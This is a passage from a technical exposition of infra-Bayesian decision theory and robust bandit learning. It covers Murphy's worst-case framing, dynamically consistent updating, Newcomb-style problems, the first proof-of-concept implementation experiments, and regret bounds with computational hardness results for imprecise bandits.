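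The agent chooses the policy that earns the most on average against an imagined adversary, whom Diffractor and Vanessa call Murphy. Murphy sees the policy and picks the distribution in the set that is worst for it. If the true environment is in the set, the policy earns at least as much on average as it would against Murphy. The more usual approach is to assume nothing about the environment and try to compete with the best policy in some fixed class, but Kosoy and Pathak report that in reinforcement learning this usually requires an infeasible amount of data.

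The mathematics is built from affine measures. Let $f$ be a function that gives the total reward for each complete history of actions and observations, and let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over histories. An affine measure $a$ adds two numbers, a weight $\lambda \ge 0$ and an offset $b \ge 0$, and values $f$ at

$$a(f) = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

Before the agent has observed anything, $\lambda$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, so this is an ordinary expected reward. An infradistribution $\Psi$ is a set of affine measures, and its value is the lowest that any of them gives:

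$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_\Psi[f] = \inf_{a \in \Psi} a(f)$$

An agent can combine infradistributions $\Psi_1, \Psi_2, \dots$ in two ways. If it has grounds for giving them probabilities $w_i$, it averages their values. If it has none, it pools their affine measures in one set and takes the minimum:

$$\text{averaged: } \sum_i w_i\, \underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\Psi_i}[f] \qquad\qquad \text{unweighted: } \min_i\, \underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\Psi_i}[f]$$

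Suppose a risky investment returns 10 in a boom and nothing in a slump, while a safe one returns 4 either way. An agent that considers a boom and a slump equally likely values the risky investment at 5 and buys it. An agent that assigns them no probabilities and judges each investment by its worst case values the risky one at 0 and buys the safe one.

An agent can also nest the two operations. It might give 95 percent probability to the hypothesis that a boom is coming, and 5 percent to a hypothesis that leaves open whether one is coming. It would value the risky investment at 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5 and buy it. An infra-Bayesian agent is therefore pessimistic only about what a hypothesis leaves open, and a danger with a small probability has only a small influence.

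Partial hypotheses can also save work. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series, describes how an agent can merge many detailed states of an environment into a few coarse ones. The agent does not specify exactly how the environment moves between the coarse states, but it still has a guarantee about its performance in the detailed environment.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

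The weight and the offset are there to make learning work. Diffractor and Vanessa explain why with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin, and the agent sees the result and says "heads" or "tails". The agent has Knightian uncertainty between two environments. In COPY, the reward is 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, the reward is 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever the agent says. If it shows heads, the reward is 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

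The agent plans to say "tails" if the coin shows tails, because this helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. The table gives the expected reward, before the toss, for each plan for what to say if the coin shows heads.

| Plan for heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best plan is to say "tails" whatever the coin shows, which guarantees 0.5.

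Now suppose the coin shows heads. Both environments gave this result a probability of 1/2, so an agent that applied Bayes' theorem to each would still not know which one it was in. Saying "heads" earns a reward of 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 for both answers, so the agent would have no reason to follow its plan.

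The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping the value of the branch that didn't happen. Let $L$ be 1 for histories that agree with the observation and 0 for all others. Each affine measure changes as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)f]\big)$$

The first part keeps only the histories that are still possible. The second adds to the offset the reward the agent would have expected from the histories that have been ruled out. In the example, the tails branch contributed 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, and these become the offsets. The heads branch keeps a weight of 0.5. Saying "tails" is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, as in the table. The values for saying "heads" are also unchanged, so the agent follows its plan, which decision theorists call dynamic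 consistency.

The weight also records how well each measure predicted what happened. If COPY had given heads only a 1 percent probability, nearly all of its value would now be in the offset, and what the agent said next would hardly affect that value. A final step rescales all the measures together so that a constant reward of 0 is worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. This doesn't change how the agent ranks its options. With only one measure, the offset adds the same amount to every option, and the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

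To be consistent in this way, the agent has to let its beliefs depend on its goals and its own policy. To update on heads, it has to know what it would have said on tails and how much reward that would have earned. If it had planned to say "heads" on tails, the offsets would be 0 and 0.25, and the better reply to heads would be "heads", with a worst case of 0.25 instead of 0. Two infra-Bayesian agents with the same prior and the same evidence may therefore have different beliefs because they have different goals, which cannot happen with Bayesian agents.

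### Newcomb's problem against an adversary

An environment in one of these sets responds to the agent's actions, but Newcomb's predictor responds to the agent's policy. Diffractor and Vanessa handle this with a set that contains one environment for each prediction the predictor might make. An agent that acts contrary to the prediction receives an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana. Murphy chooses the environment that minimises the agent's reward, so he always chooses one in which the prediction is correct. A policy of one-boxing is then worth a million dollars and a policy of two-boxing a thousand.

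This version of the trick works only for deterministic policies. A policy that one-boxes with probability 1/2 has a 50 percent chance of contradicting any definite prediction, so its expected reward is infinite.

A later part of Gelb's series, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, doesn't use the infinite reward. Instead, it uses losses between 0 and 1, which Murphy tries to make large. It also includes the predicted policy in the environment's state. If the agent departs from that policy, the history ends in a contradiction and its probability becomes zero. That history then adds nothing to the expected loss, so Murphy doesn't benefit from causing contradictions.

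In counterfactual mugging, Gelb sets the loss at 0 for winning 10,000 dollars, 0.99 for getting nothing and 1 for paying 100 dollars. If the agent's policy is to pay and Murphy chooses the correct prediction, the expected loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If Murphy instead chooses the prediction that the agent refuses, the heads branch vanishes when the agent pays, leaving a loss of 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 from the tails branch. The worst case is therefore 0.5 for paying and 0.99 for refusing, so the agent pays, as UDT recommends. The same method leads the agent to refuse in a blackmail problem like the one with the stock-trading AI.

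The method fails on one version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, in which the predictor puts in the million only if the agent would one-box on seeing it. Suppose the agent would one-box on seeing the million but takes both boxes when it is missing. Murphy can choose the false prediction that the agent would two-box on seeing the million. The predictor then leaves the million out, so the agent never gets a chance to contradict the prediction and collects 1,000 dollars. An agent that would always two-box has the same worst case, so the theory gives no reason to prefer the policy that would earn a million if the prediction were accurate.

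This problem violates a condition that Gelb calls pseudocausality. Roughly, the condition rules out problems in which a worse policy differs from the best one only in situations that never arise under the worse policy. Gelb states a theorem that if the condition holds and the agent faces the problem repeatedly, the lowest loss in the infra-Bayesian model approaches the lowest loss in the actual problem.

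A little noise in the predictor restores the condition. Suppose the predictor puts in the million by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ when it expects the agent to two-box. Each mistake gives the agent a chance to one-box and contradict the false prediction. If Murphy keeps making that prediction for $n$ rounds, only a fraction $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ of the probability survives. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 percent, less than 1 percent survives after 500 rounds. Murphy therefore does better to predict correctly in most rounds, and the agent learns to one-box when it sees the million.

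The failure in the noiseless case is arguably excusable. If a hypothesis implies that the agent will never see the million, an agent that does see it should normally abandon the hypothesis, and it can then hardly keep following the policy that is best under it. A strict defender of UDT would reply that the agent should have settled its policy before looking.

### The first implementation

Infra-Bayesianism was only theory until May 2026, when Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues presented what they describe as its first proof-of-concept implementation in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their agent handles problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state, such as choosing between the arms of a slot machine.

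An infradistribution is usually an infinite set, but the program stores only its corners, just as a list of corners is enough to describe a polygon. The update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates new corners. In each round, the agent computes the worst-case value of every policy on a finite grid, picks the policy with the highest one and draws an action from it.

The first experiment checked whether the agent, when given a single affine measure, would behave like an ordinary Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses. The researchers ran both agents on four slot machines with two arms each, using the same random seeds, and the two behaved identically.

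In the second experiment, the first arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly adversarial mechanism chose new probabilities each round, so past results did not help predict later ones. At worst, the first arm pays 0.3 on average and the second pays 0.4, so the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second. Its regret can be up to 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per round, compared with up to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for an agent that always pulls the first. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and in some of these combinations the first arm pays more on average.

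The third experiment was Newcomb's problem with 1 dollar in the transparent box and 10 dollars or nothing in the opaque one. The agent one-boxes with probability $p$. A predictor with accuracy $\alpha$ reads the policy and fills the opaque box with probability

$$q = (2\alpha - 1)\,p + (1 - \alpha)$$

The agent gets the opaque box in either case and gets the extra dollar with probability $1-p$, so its expected reward is

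$$J(p) = 10q + (1-p) = 11 - 10\alpha + (20\alpha - 11)\,p$$

This increases with $p$ if $20\alpha$ is more than 11, so one-boxing is best when the accuracy is above 0.55 and two-boxing is best below that. With a 90 percent accurate predictor, one-boxing earns 9 and two-boxing earns 2. In the simulations, the agent chose the best policy at every accuracy, unlike the value-based learners in Bell and colleagues' analysis, which can settle only on ratifiable policies. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach found the best policies in Death in Damascus and a coordination game, including when the best policy was to randomise.

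The fourth experiment tested whether the agent could learn which of two arms was better. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other did so with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, but not safe ones, the better arm was also a trap that sometimes gave a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which arm was better but assigned none to whether the world was safe or risky. The Bayesian agents assigned probabilities to both. Some were greedy, always taking the action with the highest expected reward, and others used Thompson sampling.

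| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
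| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

These figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm had a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. That arm's average reward would then be 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the other arm's. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 9.6 therefore corresponds to a single pull of the trapped arm. The greedy Bayesian agent with the badly wrong prior pulled that arm more than 60 times in the median run.

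The infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm is better in order to avoid it. In a safe world this is a mistake that adds 0.4 to its regret each round. Its median regret there was 39.6, which corresponds to avoiding the better arm in 99 rounds out of 100. The greedy Bayesian agent, whose prior was correct in that world, had a median regret of 0.4.

### How much the worst case contributed

Taking the minimum made no difference in the Newcomb experiment. The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and was uncertain only about chance. With a single measure for each policy, the worst case is just the expected reward, and the agent maximises $J(p)$. Any program that computed $J(p)$ and picked the best $p$ would have done equally well.

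A reader's comment on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation: Realizability and Decision Theory*, an earlier explanation of the theory, suggests that the theory's procedure for Newcomb's problem looks equivalent to evidential decision theory (EDT). The switch point supports this. With the traditional prizes of a million and a thousand dollars, the formula for $J(p)$ puts it at 50.05 percent, the same threshold as for EDT. The two theories differ in counterfactual mugging, but there the infra-Bayesian agent only does what UDT does with an ordinary prior. These results come from evaluating whole policies in an environment that responds to them.

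The worst case would have mattered if the agent had been unsure of the predictor's accuracy. Suppose, in an extension of the experiment that Aryal and colleagues did not run, that the agent knew only that $\alpha$ was between 0.5 and 0.9 and assigned no probabilities within that range. One-boxing guarantees an expected payoff of 5, which is its value when the predictor is guessing. Two-boxing guarantees 2, its value when the predictor is 90 percent accurate. One-boxing with probability 1/2 makes the predictor fill the box half the time whatever its accuracy, so it guarantees 10 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 5.5. The infra-Bayesian agent would therefore toss a coin. Compared with one-boxing, this gains 0.5 a round if the predictor is guessing and loses 3.5 if it is 90 percent accurate. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the accuracies would one-box and expect to earn 7.

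In the second experiment the minimum did determine the choice, but a Bayesian agent could have chosen the same arm. With a uniform prior over the permitted probabilities, the arms are worth 0.5 and 0.6 on average, so this agent also always pulls the second arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a Bayesian agent's behaviour depends on a prior that the problem doesn't determine, and they showed the damage a bad prior can do.

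The same reply applies to the trap. If a Bayesian agent that knows which arm is better assigns probability $r$ to the world being risky, it values that arm at $0.7 - 10r$ and the other at 0.3, so it avoids the better arm whenever $r$ is above 4 percent. The experiment set $r$ to 1 percent when the true figure was 99 percent. A designer who didn't know how common traps were might well have started at 50 percent, which would have made the Bayesian agent cautious too. If fewer than 4 percent of worlds are risky, always avoiding the better arm loses more on average than it saves.

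An infra-Bayesian designer has to choose what goes into the set instead of choosing $r$, and the agent's behaviour can be just as sensitive to that choice. Suppose the designer also included worlds in which the worse arm is the trap. In a single round, with the order of the arms known, the worst case would then be −9.3 for the better arm and −9.7 for the worse arm. The agent would pull the better arm, which is the trap in nearly all of the experiment's worlds. It would also pull the better arm if the designer left out the risky worlds altogether.

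Someone who can list the dangers but can't say how likely they are may still find the set easier to write down than a prior. The experiments don't test the situation that motivated the theory, in which the environment is too complex for the agent to describe. In the trap experiment, every world was among the agent's hypotheses, and the Bayesian agent failed because it gave the true one too little probability. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The agent in the second experiment keeps pulling the second arm even if the first gives more reward in every round. To do better, an agent must learn from experience which constraints the environment satisfies, as in the robust bandit problems that Kosoy and Pathak study, where regret can grow much more slowly.

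## Regret bounds and the cost of computing a robust policy

To learn which constraints its environment satisfies, a robust agent needs a class of hypotheses to choose from. A learning guarantee bounds how much the agent loses while it finds out which hypothesis holds. Theorists have mostly proved such guarantees for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees the result.

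### The robust bandit game

In the game that Kosoy and Pathak analyse, the learner knows the set of arms, the set of possible outcomes, the reward $r(x,y)$ for outcome $y$ after arm $x$, and a class of hypotheses. Each hypothesis $h$ assigns to each arm a credal set $h(x)$, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. An adversary begins by choosing the true hypothesis $h^*$ and keeps it secret. In each of $T$ rounds:

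1. The learner picks an arm $x_t$.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in $h^*(x_t)$.
3. The learner sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from that distribution.
4. The learner receives the reward $r(x_t, y_t)$.

The adversary may pick a different distribution every round and may take everything that has happened into account. An arm's guaranteed value is its expected reward under the worst distribution in its set. The benchmark $V^*$ is the best guaranteed value, and regret is the shortfall from it:

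$$V^* = \max_x\ \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)], \qquad R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T r(x_t,y_t)\right]$$

Regret compares the learner with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero.

Suppose there are two arms and two hypotheses. Under both hypotheses, the second arm gives an average reward of at least 0.4. The first arm gives at least 0.6 under one hypothesis and at least 0.3 under the other. A sensible learner pulls the first arm until its average reward falls clearly below 0.6, then switches to the second for good. If the first arm guarantees 0.6, the learner almost certainly never switches, and it gets $V^*$. If the first arm guarantees only 0.3, then $V^*$ is 0.4, and the learner was getting more than that before it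 switched. This approach, called optimism in the face of uncertainty, is to act on the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward. The learner then either gets that reward or finds out that the hypothesis is false.

### Guaranteed value and hindsight

Research on bandits with an adversary more often compares the learner with the best fixed arm in hindsight, the single arm that would have earned the most if pulled every round. The two benchmarks can be far apart. In the slot machine experiment, the infra-Bayesian agent could have a regret of up to 0.3 per round against the best fixed arm, but its regret against the guaranteed value is never above zero because it always pulls the arm with the best guarantee.

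Hindsight is the stricter benchmark, because the best fixed arm always earns at least $T V^*$ on average. With only $k$ arms, a standard algorithm called Exp3 still keeps hindsight regret to about $\sqrt{kT}$, ignoring logarithms. The weaker benchmark, $T V^*$, helps when there are infinitely many arms, or too many for this bound to be useful.

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) describes a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and each route crosses a third road. The average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road are constant but unknown. The split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. Because drivers may switch abruptly after a small change in timing, the city learns little from one setting about what a slightly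 different one would have achieved. Hindsight methods for infinitely many arms need the reward to vary regularly with the arm, for instance linearly. Kosoy's method needs only the credal set to vary regularly, so the city can estimate the two constants and plan for the worst split.

In this example, the plan with the best guarantee gives both intersections the same timing. If leisure drivers waited less at one of them, the city could let cross traffic through faster there without affecting the worst case, in which all the leisure drivers take the slower route.

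Even when the benchmark is low, a learner with low regret under every hypothesis benefits from a friendly environment, as long as some hypothesis in its class describes the friendliness. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that several hypotheses can be true at once. The learner must therefore earn about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. The paper also cites a result that, in problems with many states, regret against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Regret against the guaranteed value avoids this exponential growth.

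### An algorithm for imprecise bandits

Kosoy's algorithm, imprecise UCB, keeps a set of plausible hypotheses. It finds the one with the highest guaranteed value, then repeatedly pulls that hypothesis's best arm and averages the outcomes until the average is precise enough to rule out a substantial part of the set. It then discards every hypothesis that disagrees with the average by more than chance would explain, and starts again.

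In the class that Kosoy studies, each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the expected outcome must satisfy. The regret after $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{R}{S}\, D_Z^2\, D_W^{5/6}\, \sqrt{T} \;+\; D_Z^2\, C$$

ignoring logarithms. $D_Z$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, $D_W$ is the number of independent equations in each, and $C$ is the range of the reward. $R$ measures the size of the hypotheses in a suitable scaling, and Appel and Kosoy compare it to a condition number, which indicates how much a calculation magnifies small errors. The number of arms does not appear, because the algorithm only pulls arms that are best under some hypothesis.

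$S$ is the sine of the angle at which the equations cut the boundary of the outcome set. Suppose the possible outcomes form a disc of radius 1, and the true hypothesis confines the expected outcome to a straight line through it. $S$ is 1 if the line passes through the centre, and about 0.14 if it passes 0.99 from the centre. The worst outcome for the learner is often where the line leaves the disc. When the line is 0.99 from the centre, an error of 0.001 in its position moves that point by about 0.007, so the learner needs much better estimates than when the line passes through the centre.

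The restriction to equations matters because, according to Kosoy, simple problems in which each hypothesis is an inequality, such as "this arm gives at least a certain reward", often have poor regret bounds. The earlier two-arm example avoids this difficulty because it has so few arms and hypotheses.

The bound counts rounds and does not measure computing time. To choose an arm, the algorithm must search all plausible hypotheses and all arms for the highest guaranteed value. Computing each guaranteed value requires another search to find the adversary's choice that is worst for the algorithm.

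### Earning or learning

Appel and Kosoy took a more general approach, using the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021. In each round, a good learner should either earn close to the best possible reward or gain information that helps it do so later. The coefficient measures how much reward a learner may have to lose while learning almost nothing.

Let $\bar M$ be the learner's current estimate of what each arm does, and let $p$ be the probabilities with which it picks arms. In the version for ordinary hypotheses, where each arm has a single distribution,

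$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon = \min_p\ \max_M \left\{ \max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[f^M(a)\big] \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\big[D_H^2(\bar M(a), M(a))\big] \le \varepsilon^2 \right\}$$

Here $f^M(a)$ is the expected reward of arm $a$ under hypothesis $M$, and $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how easily two distributions can be told apart from data. The maximum covers only hypotheses that the learner could barely distinguish from its estimate using the data its choices produce.

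For example, suppose the learner estimates that arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and arm B with probability 0.4. Under a rival hypothesis, A's probability is the same but B's is 0.9. If the learner always picks A, its data can't distinguish the two hypotheses, and it loses 0.4 per round if the rival is true. If it picks B 7 percent of the time, the average squared distance is 0.07 × 0.155, or about 0.011. With $\varepsilon^2 = 0.01$, that is large enough to exclude the rival from the maximum. If the estimate is right, picking B this often lowers the expected reward by 0.007 per round.

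Appel and Kosoy changed the definition in several ways to allow for credal sets. A hypothesis now counts as close to the estimate if it permits nearly everything the estimate predicts, even if it also permits much more. They measure the learner's reward by the estimate instead of by the hypothesis's worst case, and they soften the cutoff, so a hypothesis at twice the allowed squared distance still counts with half weight. With this coefficient, their algorithm's regret is at most

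$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T}$$

where $\beta$ bounds the total error of the estimates, $\alpha$ bounds how much they overstate the reward in total, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure for each bound. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the first term grows like $\sqrt{\beta T}$. They also prove a partial converse. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no learner can keep its regret below $T^q$ for any $q < 1$.

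The estimates come from a prediction market, an idea that Appel and Kosoy took partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits on average if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts fall outside that hypothesis's credal sets. The market sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so no bettor can keep winning. This limits how often the forecasts can fall outside a true hypothesis's credal sets. With a million hypotheses and a 1 percent chance of failure, the squared errors add up to at most about 19, regardless of the number of rounds.

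Another bettor profits when the market overstates the reward. Without this bettor, the market could keep predicting 0.9 for an arm whose reward is always 0.8, since a true hypothesis that guarantees only a reward of at least 0.7 would not contradict the forecast.

For Kosoy's linear class, this approach reduces the dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis space from $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$. Appel and Kosoy also cover problems with many states, in which each round is an episode of $H$ steps and the learner chooses a policy for the whole episode. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret is of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, compared with $H^2\sqrt[3]{SAT^2}$ in earlier work that allowed larger rewards. After removing the factor of $H$ due to the larger rewards, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower once $T$ exceeds $S^7A$, which is 20 million episodes for ten states and two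 actions. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

### A learner that runs in polynomial time

Kosoy and Pathak asked when a learner could achieve this kind of regret with a feasible amount of computation. They found a case in which it can. The arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is a linear function of both, and each hypothesis requires the expected outcome $y$ after arm $x$ to satisfy

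$$Cy + Bx + d = 0$$

for matrices $B$ and $C$ and a vector $d$ that the learner doesn't know. As in Kosoy's bound, the solutions must not graze the edge of the outcome ball.

The learner writes each arm and outcome as one vector, $w = (1, x, y)$. The true equations confine the expected value of this vector to a certain flat subspace, so learning the hypothesis means learning the subspace. Without noise, the learner could add a new direction whenever it saw one. Because a single noisy outcome proves little, it instead keeps an ellipsoid, which starts small and stretches towards the averages it observes. The matrix $V$ describes the ellipsoid's shape, and the quantity

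$$p_V(x,y) = w^{\mathsf T} V^{-1} w$$

measures how unfamiliar an arm and outcome are. It is at most 1 inside the ellipsoid. Imprecise UCB starts with every hypothesis and removes some, whereas this learner starts with almost no outcomes and adds those that the adversary proves able to produce. It never has to learn about an option that the adversary doesn't use.

In each block of $n$ rounds, the simpler algorithm plays the arm with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid. This is optimistic because the ellipsoid leaves out outcomes the learner hasn't seen. If some arm has no outcome inside the ellipsoid, the algorithm tries that arm instead. At the end of the block, it enlarges the ellipsoid if the average outcome fell outside. It enlarges the ellipsoid only about $\log n$ times, and each of those blocks adds at most about $n$ to the regret. The remaining blocks add about $\sqrt n$ each.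 With $n = T^{2/3}$, total regret is about $T^{2/3}$, or 10,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The better algorithm doesn't wait for a block to run its course. It considers every possible outcome but adds a penalty for unfamiliar ones, choosing the arm that maximises

$$\min_{y}\ \big[\, r(x,y) + \lambda\, p_V(x,y)\,\big]$$

After $n$ rounds with this arm and an average outcome $\bar y_n$, the regret of the block is at most

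$$\lambda\, n\, p_V(x, \bar y_n) + \text{a term of order } n/\lambda$$

The learner can't calculate its regret because it doesn't know $V^*$, but it can calculate $n\,p_V(x,\bar y_n)$ after every round. When this number reaches 1, it ends the block and updates the ellipsoid. Suppose an arm on the edge of its ball always produces an outcome at the centre of the outcome ball. If the learner keeps choosing this arm, the blocks last 1, 2, 4 and 8 rounds and keep doubling, so a million rounds take 20 blocks. An unfamiliar outcome would end a block much sooner. In general, the number of blocks grows with $\log T$, and setting $\lambda$ to about $\sqrt T$ gives a total regret of about $\sqrt T$.

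No learner can improve on $\sqrt T$ by more than logarithmic factors, because the class includes an ordinary bandit problem for which earlier researchers had proved that limit. Kosoy and Pathak proved the $T^{2/3}$ bound mostly by themselves. They report that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to $\sqrt T$.

Choosing the arm still requires maximising, over arms, a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to rewrite the minimum as a maximum, which leaves a single maximisation with six quadratic constraints, whatever the dimensions. In 2016, Daniel Bienstock published a polynomial-time method for problems of this form. Its answers are approximate, but they can be accurate enough that the regret grows at the same rate.

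### Small changes that make the problem hard

This result is fragile. The table shows what happens when one part of the problem changes.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Arms form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) | Still easy: only the corners matter, so Exp3 works |
| Arms form a general polytope, such as a cube | NP-hard |
| Outcomes form a simplex | NP-hard |
| The arm can alter the matrix $C$ as well as the term $Bx$ | NP-hard |

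The proof for the cube turns a famous hard problem, maximum cut, into a choice of arm. The problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Let each arm assign a number $x_i$ between −1 and 1 to each point. The hypothesis, which the learner may even know, makes part of the outcome a vector $u$ whose squared length is proportional to

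$$\sum_{\text{links } ij} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

The adversary chooses the other part, $s$, which is also the reward. Since the whole outcome must lie in a ball of radius 1, the lowest reward it can choose is $-\sqrt{1-|u|^2}$. The learner therefore does best when $u$ is as long as possible. The best arm is at a corner of the cube, where every $x_i$ is −1 or 1 and the sum is four times the number of links between the groups. With 100 points, the cube has $2^{100}$ corners.

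In all three hard cases, planning (finding the best arm when the hypothesis is known) is itself hard. Learning is then hard too, because a program could plan by running a good learner against a simulated adversary.

Easy planning isn't enough either. In another of Kosoy and Pathak's examples, each arm and each hypothesis corresponds to a group of $k$ points, and the best arm under a hypothesis is the one with the same group. The adversary shows the learner the same network of points in every round. This network is consistent with any hypothesis whose points are all linked to one another, and the learner earns the full reward only by choosing an arm whose points are all linked. Finding such a group is also NP-hard.

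The case of simplex outcomes is the most limiting, because Kosoy represents a finite list of possible observations as a simplex. The tractable case therefore leaves out many ordinary problems. It also leaves out the traffic lights, since the permitted timings and traffic levels form boxes and the waiting time isn't linear in the timings.

These results rule out a single polynomial-time algorithm with low regret on every problem in the class, unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in NP, which computer scientists think very unlikely. Kosoy's regret bound still covers simplex outcomes if the learner has unlimited computing time, so the results don't show that the problems need too much data. The proofs also concern the hardest problems in each class as the dimensions grow, so a polynomial-time learner might still do well on typical problems, or on small ones such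 as a city with two intersections. Such a learner might also be possible if it accepts a small permanent shortfall, because the maximum cut proof for the cube applies only to learners that get within about $1/(32m^2)$ of the best value, where $m$ is the number of links.

### Pitt's delaying trick

Kosoy and Pathak call a learner efficient only if it runs in time polynomial in $T$ and the size of the problem's description, and its regret is at most $T^{1-\alpha}$ times a polynomial in that size, for some fixed $\alpha > 0$. They explain in a footnote that requiring only polynomial time and regret that grows more slowly than $T$ would be too weak, because any learner could meet that requirement through Pitt's delaying trick, in which a slow learner postpones its long computation until it has so much data that the computation takes time polynomial in the amount of data.

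Suppose a learner needs $2^d$ computation steps to find a good arm in a problem of dimension $d$. A programmer can make it pull an arbitrary arm for the first $2^d$ rounds and only then do the calculation. By then $T$ is at least $2^d$, so the calculation takes no more than $T$ steps and counts as fast. The wait adds a fixed amount of regret, which becomes negligible as $T$ goes to infinity. For $d = 50$ and one round per second, the wait would last about 36 million years.

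The stronger requirement excludes this learner, because it may have lost an amount proportional to $2^d$ by the end of the wait. Under a bound such as $d^2\sqrt T$, the loss at that point could be at most $d^2\,2^{d/2}$. For $d = 50$, this is about 13,000 times less than $2^{50}$.

Any criterion that applies only in the limit, including logical induction and bounded inductive rationality, allows the same kind of delay. A proof that some algorithm meets such a criterion in polynomial time therefore gives little information about how much computation the algorithm would need to produce useful answers.

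Even the stronger requirement allows very slow learning. It allows $\alpha = 0.01$, for which halving the average regret takes $2^{100}$ times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for $\sqrt T$. Large constants can also make a bound uninformative for many rounds. In the smallest version of Kosoy and Pathak's problem, the arm and the outcome are single numbers between −1 and 1, the reward equals the outcome, and $S$ is 1. Over a million rounds, the explicit form of their bound allows a regret of about 80 million, although no learner's regret could exceed 2 million. The bound becomes informative only after about 13 billion rounds. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

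### From bandits to many states

Bandit problems leave out the changing states found in most reinforcement learning. Appel and Kosoy's bound covers such states only when they are few enough to list in a table, since the regret grows with $S^{3/2}$, where $S$ is the number of states. A system that acts on camera images has far more possible states than any table could hold, so developers use neural networks to generalise from states the system has seen to those it hasn't.

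Kosoy and Pathak don't discuss neural networks, and their method would not apply to them directly. It relies on a linear reward, linear equations and round sets to find the most promising arm. A neural network's predictions are not linear in its parameters, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the optimistic choice that the regret bound depends on.

Their proposals for further work stay closer to the present theory. They want to find other classes of hypotheses that have efficient learners. Such classes will need some structure that makes planning easy and something more to make learning easy. They also ask which subroutines, or oracles, would be enough to make learning efficient if the time spent running them didn't count. Finally, they propose applying their techniques to Appel and Kosoy's setting, which includes problems with a table of states. Appel and Kosoy had left open whether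 any polynomial-time algorithm achieves regret of order $\sqrt T$ there, with a factor polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps.

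## The dispute over whether learned systems need explicit criteria

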